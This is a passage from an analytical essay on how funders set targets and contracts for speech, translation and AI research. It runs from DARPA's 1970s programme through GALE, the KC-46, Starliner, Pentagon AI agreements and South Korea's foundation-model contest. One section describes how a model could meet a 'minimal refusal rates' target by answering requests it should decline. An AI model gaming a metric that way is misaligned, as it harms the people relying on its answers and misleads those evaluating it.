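CMU met the target partly by exploiting restrictions that the panel had permitted in writing, and performance fell once they were relaxed. Reddy reports that Harpy got 2% of words wrong on strings of spoken digits. The error rate was 7% without tuning to the individual speaker and as much as 11% over a telephone. The official test did not cover telephone speech because the panel had dropped it from its plans in 1971.

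Flexibility also didn't count toward the target. CMU designed Hearsay-II to respond sensibly to sentences outside a fixed grammar. Separate programs for sounds, syllables, words and phrases posted guesses on a shared "blackboard", and the system pursued the most promising ones. Erman and colleagues attribute Harpy's higher accuracy to a wider search, better rules for the joins between words, and much more debugging and tuning. Harpy needed less computation, and its designers settled its structure earlier, while the Hearsay-II and HWIM teams were still making major changes late in the programme. Erman and colleagues considered Harpy excellent for a simple, tightly constrained language, but expected it to be hard to extend to tasks that needed more complex knowledge.

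Still, the programme produced methods that outlasted the test. Bruce Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, describes Harpy as growing out of a systematic comparison of two earlier CMU systems, Hearsay-I and Dragon. James Baker's Dragon, first shown in 1974, represented speech as a Markov model, a network with a probability for each move between states. It was more accurate than Hearsay-I but five to ten times slower. Lowerre kept the single network, dropped the probabilities and searched only the best few paths.

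Probabilities later returned in CMU's Sphinx, a statistical system demonstrated in 1987. According to *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon* (Reddy, 1989), it was the first system to recognise large-vocabulary continuous speech accurately from any speaker. IBM was developing the statistical approach in the 1970s without ARPA money, so DARPA's programme does not deserve all the credit for it. Hearsay-II's influence was mostly outside speech, where researchers used its blackboard design for image understanding and protein crystallography. *Natural Language Processing in Speech Understanding Systems* (Holmes, 1992) mentions the argument that the programme contributed more to artificial intelligence than to speech science.

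Dragon and Hearsay-II both influenced later work, though neither clearly met the target, so the final scores are a poor guide to their influence. DARPA got both systems because it funded several approaches for five years and set the deadline at the end. Reddy thought the most important factor in CMU's success was building several "throw-away" systems instead of a single carefully planned one. A demanding target after one year would have made that harder, much as Manso's model predicts.

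### Why the funding stopped

DARPA ended the programme when its five years were up and did not start another like it. The linguist Mark Liberman says there was no US research funding for speech recognition or machine translation from 1975 to 1986, and attributes this to Pierce's criticisms. But Pierce published those in 1966 and 1969, before ARPA began the programme, so they cannot be the whole explanation.

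The panel had asked for an artificial syntax in 1971, so DARPA can hardly have been surprised that Harpy understood only sentences from a fixed grammar, although a popular version of the story says the agency felt cheated when it found out. DARPA may still have found the result too limited to use. Possibly the programme had also already shown what it set out to show. At least one researcher argued this as early as 1973, and said that ARPA should leave the subject now that Xerox, IBM and Bell had entered it.

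The winter was also less severe for applied work. *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application* (Breaux, Curran and Huff, 1977) reported in December 1977 that more than a dozen government agencies were supporting voice technology and that money was moving from basic research to engineering. DARPA returned to speech in the 1980s under Strategic Computing, a programme that also paid for an autonomous vehicle. Its planners wanted a system that understood 10,000 words in an office or 500 in a noisy place. The Good Science Project notes that they chose such benchmarks to suit particular military uses, which gave the numbers a purpose that the 1971 vocabulary target had lacked.

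### Common tasks and hidden tests

The 1976 scores were hard to compare because the teams had used different tasks, grammars, speakers and microphones. When DARPA resumed regular funding of speech research in 1986, its programme manager Charles Wayne removed most of those differences by giving every team the same task and training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then scored every system on a hidden test set. This arrangement became known as the common task method.

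In one such task, people asked a computer about air travel. *BBN BYBLOS and HARC February 1992 ATIS Benchmark Results* (Kubala, Barry and colleagues, 1992) reports NIST's official scores for seven systems. BBN's had the lowest weighted error, 43.7, on 687 utterances. A wrong answer counted twice as much as no answer, so a system that declined every question would have scored 100 and one that was always wrong 200. This gave teams a reason to make their systems decline to answer when unsure, which a plain count of correct answers would not have done. But the score covered only the utterances that NIST considered evaluable, so how a system handled the rest did not affect it.

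Hidden tests need protection over several years. For BOLT, a later DARPA translation programme, NIST planned to keep about 200,000 words of test data in each language sealed through every phase. Teams would get detailed corrections only on a separate development set. Repeated scoring can still make a hidden test less reliable, and researchers have used contests on the Kaggle website to measure how much this happens.

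Liberman thinks Wayne's method rid the field of what Pierce had called glamour and deceit. It let a sponsor compare teams on equal terms and follow progress from year to year, and it let researchers find out quickly whether a small change helped. People who had objected to two official tests a year later tested their own systems every hour. Many groups joined without any DARPA funding, which suggests that they valued the shared data and the comparison even without the money.

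By Liberman's account, some engineers opposed the method because they doubted that measurement could make an impossible goal achievable, and some speech researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade. Constant scoring also favours small improvements to existing systems. A researcher who tests every hour will keep a change that improves today's system by half a point but may abandon a new approach that starts ten points behind, even if it would eventually do better.

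A shared task can also make a field look more advanced than it is. Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* reported that error rates for conversation were about ten times as high as for simpler problems, even with little background noise. In NIST's tests, systems got 25 to 30% of words wrong in telephone conversations and did even worse on meetings recorded from a few feet away. But these figures came from the same kind of shared test, which NIST could make harder to expose the weakness, and DARPA could then fund work on it.

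### GALE

In 2005 DARPA tied the common task method to a team's funding. Its GALE programme (Global Autonomous Language Exploitation) aimed to translate Arabic and Mandarin speech and text into English and to extract the information military users needed. DARPA hired teams led by IBM, SRI and BBN for up to five years. The Spokesman-Review's *Nothing is getting lost in translation* reported that DARPA would test the teams every year and could then drop the worst one or close the whole programme. A team could lose a lot of money by failing a test, since BBN alone received $16 million for the second year, according to Speech Technology's *DARPA Awards BBN Technologies $16 Million in Defense Funding*.

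GALE's final goal was 90 to 95% accuracy by 2010. *High tech federal agency trying to build a better translator*, in the Southeast Missourian, expressed doubt that even people were that accurate. In slides for DARPA, Olive (2006) listed the accuracy of existing systems as 55% for text and 35% for speech, and GALE's goals for the following year as 75% and 65%. Requiring such a large improvement in the first year favours a team that already has a good system and can tune it.

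Roukos (2006) of IBM describes the first go/no-go test, which covered news broadcasts, broadcast conversations, newswire and web postings, with about 10,000 words of each. This sample was much broader than the 22 to 184 sentences of 1976, and half of it was informal language, which is difficult to translate automatically.

DARPA measured accuracy with the human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER). An editor compares the machine's output with a good reference translation and makes the fewest changes needed to give the output the same meaning. HTER is the number of changes divided by the number of words in the reference, and accuracy is roughly 100% minus HTER. Unlike a simple automatic comparison, HTER does not penalise a correct translation for using different words from the reference.

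However, it counts all changes equally. Suppose the reference is "The minister did not meet the rebels in Cairo on Tuesday" and the machine produces "The minister met the rebels in Cairo on Tuesday". The editor only has to insert "never" before "met". One change in 11 words gives an accuracy of 91%, within GALE's final goal, for a sentence that means the opposite of the original. A team that worked only for the score would have no more reason to fix this mistake than a misplaced adjective.

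Human editing is also too slow for hourly experiments, so teams needed automatic scores. Roukos compared two: BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, and the edit rate calculated without a human editor. The two agreed closely for all three teams (R² between 0.89 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement), so either was convenient for tuning. But this agreement does not show that either score detects the errors readers care about.

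Speech Technology's *GALE Winds Blow at BBN* reports that BBN met or exceeded its annual goals for newswire and broadcast news in the first two years, but gives no results for conversations or web postings. All three teams were still in the programme in the third year, so DARPA had not used its power to drop one.

BBN's methods for passing the tests included real engineering. It planned to combine transcription, translation and information extraction in one process, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA names BBN Technologies to build language translator*. In the third phase its translations scored best among the teams in both Arabic and Chinese, but some documents still missed the targets. BBN identified the causes of most of the errors in those documents and proposed remedies. It found that Chinese was significantly harder than Arabic, for human translators as well as for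 machines, and decided to put special effort into Chinese in the next phase. Here the threshold directed work towards the system's weakest results, which a bonus for the average score might not have done.

BBN also passed every third-phase target for "distillation", the extraction of information in answer to a query. The queries followed set patterns, such as one in Roukos's slides for finding where a named person had been and when. Teams could prepare for these patterns in advance, so a pass is weaker evidence of how well a system would answer questions an analyst might think up during a crisis.

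Translation software was useful well before it approached the final target. Olive describes a ten-person team at US Central Command that handled 5,000 Arabic documents a week in May 2005 and sent only 300 of them to human translators. He rated the software available then, at 55% accuracy on text, as good enough for triage. Analysts can tolerate many errors when sorting documents because a person will translate the important ones. If they act on the machine translation alone, they need to know how often it drops a "not", which a score of 95% would not measure.

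## Fixed-price development contracts in defence and space

DARPA could require its translation teams to reach a set score because each year's test resembled the last. Builders of aircraft and spacecraft often learn partway through a project that the specification has to change, and then they and the buyer have to settle who pays for the change.

### Fixed prices and the cost of changes

Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, modelled this problem using facts from private construction. Before work starts, a buyer decides how complete a design to draw up and whether to pay a fixed price or reimburse the contractor's costs plus a fee ("cost-plus"). A fixed price encourages the contractor to keep costs down, but if the design turns out to be incomplete, the two sides have to renegotiate any changes, and delay and argument use up some of the changes' value. Under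 cost-plus, the contractor has little reason to keep costs down, but it accepts changes readily because the buyer pays for them.

In a simplified version, let S be the saving that a fixed price brings, q the chance that the project needs a change and F the cost of renegotiating. If changes cause no friction under cost-plus, the buyer should choose a fixed price when

S > qF

Suppose a fixed price would save $1 million on the hospital triage model, but a change would force a renegotiation that wastes $3 million. With a 60% chance of a change, the expected waste is $1.8 million, so cost-plus is better. The funder could also pay for a fuller specification. If $300,000 of design work cuts the chance of a change to 10%, a fixed price is $400,000 better than cost-plus. If the same reduction costs $2 million, because nobody yet knows how doctors will use the software, a fixed price is $1.3 million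 worse. Bajari and Tadelis conclude that buyers should prefer cost-plus for more complex projects.

Evidence from construction is broadly consistent with this. *Auctions versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis) examined private building contracts in Northern California from 1995 to 2000 and found that buyers awarded only 18% by open competitive bidding. The analysis suggests that auctions do poorly when a project is complex, its design is incomplete and few firms can bid. Auctions may also prevent the buyer from using the contractor's expertise during design. In highway repair, where governments hold auctions, *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2004) found that bidders allow for the cost of later changes. The version published in 2014 put that cost at 7.5 to 14% of the winning bid. A road is much easier to specify than an AI system,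 so the cost for AI could well be higher.

An AI team often discovers what its system should do while building it. Six months into the triage project, the team might find that nurses paste in text from old notes and that this text causes the model to make errors. Under a cost-plus contract, the funder can order a new test and pay for it. Under a fixed-price milestone contract, the funder has to renegotiate, and the team can ask for more money or refuse. So the contract tends to contain only the safety tests that someone thought of before work began. This problem differs from the one in the multitask model because it arises even if the team would gladly do the extra testing.

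A funder could reimburse costs while an AI research team is still working out what to build, and pay a fixed price for work that is easy to specify, such as running 30,000 test cases and reporting every error. Bajari and Tadelis's model is about cost and renegotiation, so it doesn't establish that funders should reimburse costs for all AI research. Cost-plus contracts also give a team no more reason to look for failures than a grant does.

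### The KC-46 tanker

In 2011 the US Air Force hired Boeing to turn its 767 airliner into a refuelling tanker, the KC-46, under a fixed-price contract with a $4.9 billion ceiling for development. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, soon found that both sides expected costs to exceed the ceiling. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Boeing had by then allocated about 80% of its reserve for unexpected problems, with about five years of work left.

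The price ceiling protected the government's budget. Cheddar's *Cautionary tale* puts Boeing's losses on the tanker at $7 billion, and Breaking Defense's *Boeing runs up fresh $565M loss on KC-46 tanker* (2026) reports another loss in the last quarter of 2025. But the Air Force did not get a sound aircraft on time. When GAO reviewed the programme in 2019, the Air Force was accepting tankers with known defects, limiting some refuelling operations and withholding 20% of the payment for each aircraft until Boeing fixed the defects.

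Two of the defects show how the specification affected who paid for repairs. Operators guide the refuelling boom with cameras that gave poor pictures in some light, and Boeing had to fix them at its own expense. The boom was also too stiff for the A-10, a light attack aircraft that could not push against it hard enough to refuel. But Boeing had built what the Air Force had approved, so in 2019 the Air Force agreed to pay another $55.5 million for a redesign.

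GAO still thought other programmes could learn from the contract, because the fixed price and a clause requiring Boeing to correct deficiencies shielded the government from some of the extra cost. But Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told Cheddar that a cost-plus contract might have been better for both sides, and that under a fixed price the government has to "let the contractor kind of do what it wants". The chief executive of L3Harris, another defence company, said the company had passed on two attractive projects because of the risk in fixed-price contracts. If careful firms decline such work, the funder may be left with bidders who underestimate how hard it is.

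GAO's *Air Force Needs More Focused Metrics and a Risk-Based Mitigation Plan* (2026) found that the tanker fleet missed its standards for availability and capability in every year from 2019 to 2025. This doesn't settle the argument about the tanker, because the fleet also includes the much older KC-135 and the standards don't specifically measure whether an aircraft can refuel another one.

The most useful part of the KC-46 contract for AI funders is the payment withheld after delivery. In the triage project, the funder could pay $8 million on the agreed schedule and withhold the other $2 million until the model had worked in hospitals for a year. The team would have a reason to care about the second year's patients, if someone recorded the errors.

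GAO's broader complaint is that the Defense Department commits to plans too early. According to Legis1's summary of GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), the department must secure long-term funding before military leaders fully understand what they need, which encourages it to award large development contracts quickly. When a fixed-price contract is signed at that point, the design is incomplete and changes are expensive, and Bajari and Tadelis would expect fixed prices to do worst under those conditions.

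### Small contracts and adjustable milestones

The Defense Department also buys research through thousands of small contracts under the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme. A firm first gets a small award to study an idea and may then compete for a larger one to build a prototype. DARPA's *SBIR Sample OT for Prototypes*, a template for the second stage, sets a fixed payment for each milestone.

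Vivek Bhattacharya's *An Empirical Model of R&D Procurement Contests* (2021) treats the US Department of Defense's SBIR programme as a contest with several rounds. He used data on research and procurement contracts to estimate the firms' research costs, how uncertain the results were and how the firms and the department divided the gains, then calculated what would happen under different rules. Simple changes, such as inviting more firms, could achieve up to half the social gain of the best design but would leave the department worse off. A funder that looks only at its own budget may therefore support too few competing approaches.

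*Opening up Military Innovation*, by Sabrina Howell and three co-authors, compared two ways of choosing topics in the Air Force's part of SBIR. The Air Force conventionally described the technology it wanted, but under "open" topics firms could propose any technology they thought it could use. Howell and her co-authors compared firms just above and just below the cut-off for an award, which should have been similar in other respects. Winning an open award made a firm more likely to raise venture capital and to win later defence contracts outside SBIR, while winning a conventional award mostly made it more likely to win another SBIR award.

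The comparison supports letting the contractor help write the specification. The main change was in who chose the topic, so it doesn't test milestone payment. A firm can also win investment or a follow-on contract with a product that later proves unreliable.

ARPA-E, the US agency for advanced energy research, usually reimburses its teams' costs but still sets them milestones. *Know When to Fold 'Em* (2020), Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney's study of the agency's internal records, describes programme directors who reviewed projects every quarter, rewrote milestones as the research developed, and changed or ended projects that were doing badly. The directors used milestones mainly to decide what to do next. A team that missed one could explain the problem and agree a new milestone, whereas under a fixed-price contract it would also be arguing about a payment. The risk is that a sympathetic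 director keeps revising milestones for a team that will never succeed.

### Two capsules under the same kind of contract

NASA's Commercial Crew Program comes closest to a controlled comparison. In September 2014, NASA gave Boeing and SpaceX fixed-price contracts to develop capsules that would carry astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA paid both companies at milestones, and both had to meet its safety requirements before regular flights could begin. The table uses seat prices that NASA's inspector general estimated in November 2019.

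| | Boeing's Starliner | SpaceX's Crew Dragon |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum contract value in 2014 | $4.2 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Estimated price per seat | $90 million | $55 million |
| Flight tests of the escape system | From the launch pad | From the launch pad and in mid-flight |
| First uncrewed flight to orbit | December 2019; missed the station | March 2019; docked |
| First crewed flight | June 2024; capsule returned empty | May 2020; crew returned in the capsule |

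Starliner's first flight failed because the capsule's clock was wrong by about 11 hours, which made it fire its thrusters at the wrong time and use too much fuel. Boeing had tested the software in segments but had never run the whole mission from launch to docking in a single test. Its programme manager denied that cost was the reason. Boeing set aside $410 million, mostly for a second uncrewed flight, which reached the station in May 2022. The fixed price therefore gave Boeing a large financial reason to avoid a failed demonstration, but Boeing still did not run the test that would probably have caught the fault.

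In April 2019, a SpaceX capsule exploded during a ground test of its escape engines. SpaceX redesigned the part at fault and tested the escape system during a launch in January 2020. Boeing relied instead on analysis and a test from the launch pad. NASA accepted both approaches, so companies with the same type of contract could offer quite different evidence of safety.

Starliner took off with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024 for a mission of 8 to 14 days. The capsule leaked helium, and five of its thrusters failed as it approached the station. Later ground tests indicated that overheated Teflon seals had obstructed propellant flow, according to Particle.news' *NASA Labels Boeing Starliner Test a Type A Mishap*. Thrusters had also failed on the uncrewed flight two years earlier. NASA brought the capsule home empty after 93 days, and the astronauts returned in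 a SpaceX Dragon in March 2025, about nine months after launch.

In February 2026 NASA published its investigation of Starliner's crewed test flight and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters* (2026) notes that the Challenger and Columbia accidents are in the same category, although nobody was hurt on Starliner. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026), the investigators found hardware failures, cultural problems and gaps in qualification, the testing that shows a part can withstand flight conditions.

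They also blamed NASA. *NASA chief classifies Starliner flight as "Type A" mishap* (Berger, 2026) reports that the agency's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote to all staff acknowledging shortcomings at both organisations. *NASA Releases Starliner Test Findings, Declares Type A Mishap* (Particle.news) reports that Isaacman said NASA's wish to keep two companies able to carry crew had influenced engineering and operational decisions.

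Boeing had to pay for Starliner's delays because its contract was fixed-price. It has lost about $2 billion on the program, most of which NASA would probably have paid under a cost-plus contract. SpaceX also had a fixed-price contract, so the payment form can't explain why its capsule worked and Boeing's did not. SpaceX had been flying cargo to the space station in an earlier Dragon since 2012, so it started with a design that had already been to orbit. It could also sell Crew Dragon flights to private customers, which gave it a commercial reason to make the capsule reliable. With only two companies to compare, nobody can separate the effects of these advantages from differences in management or luck.

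The case does show that an acceptance test is weaker when the buyer has its own reason to want the supplier to pass. NASA had paid for two capsules to avoid depending on one company, so it had a reason to want Boeing to pass. The inspector general's November 2019 audit found that NASA had already agreed to pay Boeing $287.2 million above its fixed prices, partly to keep it in the programme as a second provider. An AI funder that has promised a national model or a military system by a certain date would be in a similar position if its only remaining team asked it to accept a doubtful result.

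A fixed-price contract can still change after a failure. In November 2025 NASA cut its firm order from six Starliner missions to four and decided that the first would carry only cargo.

### What happens after a prototype

The US Defense Department often pays for military AI prototypes through other transaction agreements. In March 2025 the defence secretary ordered the department to use them by default in its main process for buying software. GAO's *Improved Contracting Data Would Help DOD Assess Effectiveness* (2025) found that the department's spending commitments under these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. Growth may have slowed since then. GovWin's December 2025 market analysis, *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use*, found no real increase after the secretary's order.

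The department doesn't know how many of these prototypes lead to a product. When a prototype succeeds, the department can order production through another agreement of the same kind or through a standard contract, but it systematically tracks only the agreements. For the 2023 report to Congress, officials collected figures on the standard contracts by hand and listed 48 that had followed prototypes. GAO checked the list and found that only seven belonged on it. Most of the others were agreements like those used for the prototypes.

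GAO also followed 18 weapon systems that had started as prototypes under these agreements. Ten had moved to standard contracts or planned to, usually with more development and testing first. Two planned to use the power to go straight into production without a new competition, two planned to deliver everything through further prototype agreements, and four had not decided.

Officials told GAO that standard contracts gave them more protection than other transaction agreements, some of which, for example, let the contractor withdraw without the government's consent. They also said that the direct route into production lacked provisions for maintenance, which matters for any system that has to keep working after its demonstration.

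Problems can still arise after a prototype passes. In one of the largest production agreements, the Army agreed to pay Microsoft up to $21.9 billion over ten years for augmented-reality headsets, which show soldiers information over their view of the battlefield. The headsets then had hardware and software problems. After committing about $1.4 billion by April 2025, the Army reduced the programme and planned a new competition to design a replacement.

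GAO does not blame the type of agreement for every failure. The Army cancelled a long-range howitzer in 2023 because the gun could not withstand repeated firing, a problem GAO attributes to immature technology. Officials said that even a well-written agreement cannot make up for a badly planned purchase. All 18 systems GAO selected came from programmes that had used these agreements, so the sample cannot show whether standard contracts would have done better.

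### The agreements with AI companies

In June 2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI an other transaction agreement to build prototypes using its most advanced AI. *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (Department of Defense, 2025) calls it a "fixed amount, prototype" agreement worth $200 million, but the department committed only $1,999,998 at the start, or 1% of the total. A month later the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same ceiling (CDAO, 2025). Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the department would have to exercise all its options to reach the full amounts. Each company therefore had more to gain from being chosen for further work than from the first payment.

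In September 2026, The Intercept obtained over 400 pages of contract documents through a lawsuit, though the Pentagon had blacked out much of the text. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the AI companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

None of the four agreements has a public milestone that ties payment to reliability or safety testing. The redactions may hide one, and the department may test the systems separately. But the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks* points out that some research contracts might not require testing or a risk assessment.

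The nearest public item is a task called "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict dangers their next models might pose. The AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* quotes the institute's chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, who wants independent assessors to do this instead. Khlaaf's objection is reasonable if the forecasts affect what the department buys, because a company that describes its next model as dangerous might lose a sale. But the developer knows things about the model that an outsider would take months to find out, so a funder would do well to pay for forecasts from both.

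One clause in the released files does concern a model's behaviour. It asks OpenAI for a version with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would seldom turn down a military request. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found the clause in an updated version of the contract. OpenAI says the document was an early draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later. It is unclear whether the clause was ever binding.

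A low refusal rate would be an easy target to measure, but a model could easily meet it by answering requests it should decline. Suppose a model gets 1,000 requests and should decline 50 of them, because it lacks the information to answer or because the action would be unlawful. A model that declines exactly those 50 has a refusal rate of 5%, while one that answers everything has a rate of zero and gets all 50 wrong. The air-travel tests of 1992 avoided this problem by penalizing a wrong answer twice as heavily as no answer.

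The department also changed what it wanted after signing the agreements. In January 2026 it announced that new contracts would allow "any lawful use" of AI (Inside Government Contracts, *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026). The department's AI strategy also calls for the newest models within 30 days of release, according to LexBlog. That may be enough time to run a benchmark, but it leaves little time to see how a model behaves in long use or to investigate a rare failure.

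Anthropic fell out with the department in February because it wanted to keep limits on military use. The government moved to cancel Anthropic's contracts, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement hours after describing a possible deal to his staff. According to Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026), Altman told employees that the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", a layered set of controls. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) records that the department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk by early March. Google accepted "all lawful use" in April, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). In May the department announced agreements with seven companies for its classified networks.

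Bajari and Tadelis's model helps explain why such a change can be so hard to negotiate, though this dispute was about permitted uses more than price. The 2025 agreements covered prototypes, so when the department wanted to put the systems on classified networks, it had to renegotiate with companies that already knew its needs. Having several suppliers gave it the kind of alternative NASA had hoped to have in Boeing, but it also meant that a company insisting on stricter limits could lose the work to one that accepted looser ones.

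Other agencies are tying money to results more explicitly. The Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612* is a template for its Genesis Mission to speed up science with AI. Under the template, a team can receive funding for later milestones only after the department confirms that it has met the completion criteria for earlier ones. Whether this rewards reliability will depend on each project's criteria.

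Such criteria are difficult to write. When GAO asked four federal bodies, including the Defense Department, about buying AI, officials named defining requirements, early testing and continuous evaluation among their main problems. GAO also recorded a concern that a model's performance may degrade over time. Agencies told GAO that they buy AI as a service, with the vendor continuously supplying results. A monthly fee that falls when the error rate rises would suit this arrangement better than a single payment on delivery, but the agency would have to keep checking the model's answers for as long as it used them.

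## South Korea's national AI model competition

In June 2025 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched a competition to build AI models that would make the country less dependent on American and Chinese ones. The ministry published a marking scheme and later, under pressure, every team's marks from one round, so outsiders can work out which kinds of work the competition rewarded. The Pentagon's agreements with AI companies, by contrast, have no public milestone for reliability.

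Each team had to build a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt to their own uses. According to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026), the target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research; the mobile operator SK Telecom; Naver Cloud, whose parent runs a large search engine; NC AI, an offshoot of a games company; and the start-up Upstage. It planned to cut the five teams to two.

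The ministry gives teams mainly data and access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. For the second half of 2026, each remaining team gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips. A ministry official said renting that many for six months would cost about 40 billion won (just under $30 million), according to *GPU Support Worth 120 Billion Won for Three "National AI" Teams* (Ahn, 2026).

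The competition uses push funding with stage gates, so a team that fails a gate loses the computing for the next stage. For a start-up that could not otherwise afford a thousand chips, this loss may hurt as much as a missed milestone payment. At the second gate, a team advanced if it beat at least one rival, whether or not it had met the 95% target, so the teams had much the same incentives as contestants for a prize.

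### The first gate and the "from scratch" rule

On 15 January 2026 the ministry dropped two teams, although it had planned to drop only one. Digital Today reports that NC AI missed the benchmark threshold. Naver Cloud cleared it, but the ministry disqualified the team for reusing part of another company's model.

The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that each team had to train its model "from scratch", with its own architecture, data and training process. Teams could use open-source tools, but they had to start from new weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's answers. No outside licence could restrict what a team did with its finished model.

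Naver's model interpreted images with a vision encoder, which turns a picture into numbers the rest of the model can process. Naver had taken the encoder and its trained weights from Qwen, an open model by the Chinese company Alibaba. The licence allowed this, but Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister, said that a team using an open model should reset the weights completely and retrain them on data it had secured itself.

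The rule barred teams from taking a strong open model and training it further, which would have been an easier way to get a high score. Each team had to use part of its limited computing power to teach its model things that open models already do well. For example, SK Telecom planned to add multimodal capabilities (handling images or sound as well as text) in the second stage, and Naver's disqualification showed that SK Telecom would have to train those parts itself.

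Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, thinks the rule is misdirected because national independence depends on the right to modify and run a model, wherever its parts came from. This is a good objection in Naver's case, since Alibaba cannot take back an encoder that Naver already holds under an open licence. But borrowed weights can carry faults that the borrower cannot trace to the training data. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University defended the decision, saying the government wants to use these models in national infrastructure, but added that the ministry may need to define independence more concretely.

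Ten outside experts read the teams' technical reports and training logs to check that the models were original, since benchmark scores would not have shown whether a team had used an encoder from another model.

LG came first with 90.2 points out of 100, against an average of 79.7. The ministry then held an extra selection to fill the empty place and chose Motif Technologies, a start-up with a small research staff. Critics complained that the ministry had changed its own rules. Choi (2026) reports in *Five of Eight Reviewers for Extra Team Had Served Before* that five of the eight reviewers who chose Motif had sat on earlier panels, three of them on the panel for the first gate.

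### The second gate

On 18 August 2026 the ministry dropped Motif, even though its model, Motif 3, had the best benchmark results of the four. According to the ministry, Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and first outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Artificial Analysis, a private American company, combines nine benchmarks into one score.

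The index was worth 25 of the 100 points. A Korean test run by the National Information Society Agency (NIA) was worth 15, and an assessment by ten experts was worth 35. The remaining 25 came from users who tried the models, with 15 from 49 professional users and 10 from 185 members of the public.

The marks in the table come from *Science Ministry Releases Detailed Scores* (Choi, Ahn and Seo, 2026), and the index scores come from *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026).

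| | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index score before conversion | 35 | 37 | 31 | 47 |
| Benchmarks (40 points) | 22.2 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 24.6 |
| Experts (35 points) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Users (25 points) | 19.1 | 18.1 | 18.9 | 14.1 |
| Total | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

Motif finished last, 3.2 points behind LG, the lowest-scoring team to advance. It scored 4.0 points more than LG on benchmarks, but 2.4 fewer from the experts and 4.8 fewer from the users. Without the users' marks, LG would have been eliminated instead, with 50.1 points to Upstage's 51.8, Motif's 51.7 and SK Telecom's 51.5. Without the experts' marks, Motif would still have come last.

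Ryu said that no single part had been decisive and that the public's marks had not affected the outcome. He was right about the public, because without their 10 points Motif would still have been 1.3 points behind LG. Without the professional users' 15 points, it would have been 0.3 points behind. Removing both groups' marks would have changed the result.

Motif complained that its lead of 16 index points over LG had shrunk to about four in the marking. The published figures suggest this happened because the ministry gave a quarter of a mark for each index point, as 25 marks for a 100-point scale would imply. SK Telecom's 35 became 8.8, and Motif's 47 became 11.9. No team could get anywhere near 100, so more than half of the 25 marks did not help distinguish between the teams.

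A different method of converting index scores into marks would have changed which teams stayed in the competition. If the ministry had given the full 25 marks to the team with the best index score and scaled the others in proportion, SK Telecom and Upstage would each have had just over 80 points in total, Motif about 78.9 and LG about 77.7. A funder that publishes the weight of each part of an evaluation should therefore also publish how it will convert the raw scores.

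In *Is Motif's Objection Justified?* (2026), Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University defends how the ministry calculated the scores. Lee argues that nobody knows exactly what a gap of several index points means, so the scoring should not magnify it. Lee also warns that if the index alone had decided the winner, every team would have focused only on raising its index score from the next round on.

The users' scores may be biased because the raters knew which company had made each model. LG and SK Telecom are household names in Korea, which may have helped them. Fame is unlikely to fully explain the scores, since Upstage, a start-up, received 18.1, although its model was also linked to Daum, a well-known internet portal. Users may have been judging the website around a model as much as the model itself.

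### Points for safety and reliability

Safety and reliability carried few points. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* reports that they were two of the seven areas in NIA's 15-point test, along with mathematics, knowledge, long documents, Korean and following instructions. If the areas counted equally, each was worth about 2.1 points. Raising a model's safety result from 85% to 95% would then have earned 0.2 points, slightly less than a team would have earned from one extra point on the index. The best team scored 13.4 on the whole test and the worst scored 12.7, a difference of only 0.7 points.

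Other parts of the scoring may have rewarded reliability indirectly. The index includes a test of hallucination, a model's tendency to invent facts. The experts may also have given LG's model credit for reliability and risk management, since the ministry praised it for both. Neither is named in the published criteria for the experts' 35 points, which were development strategy, technology and results, future plans, and effects on the Korean AI industry.

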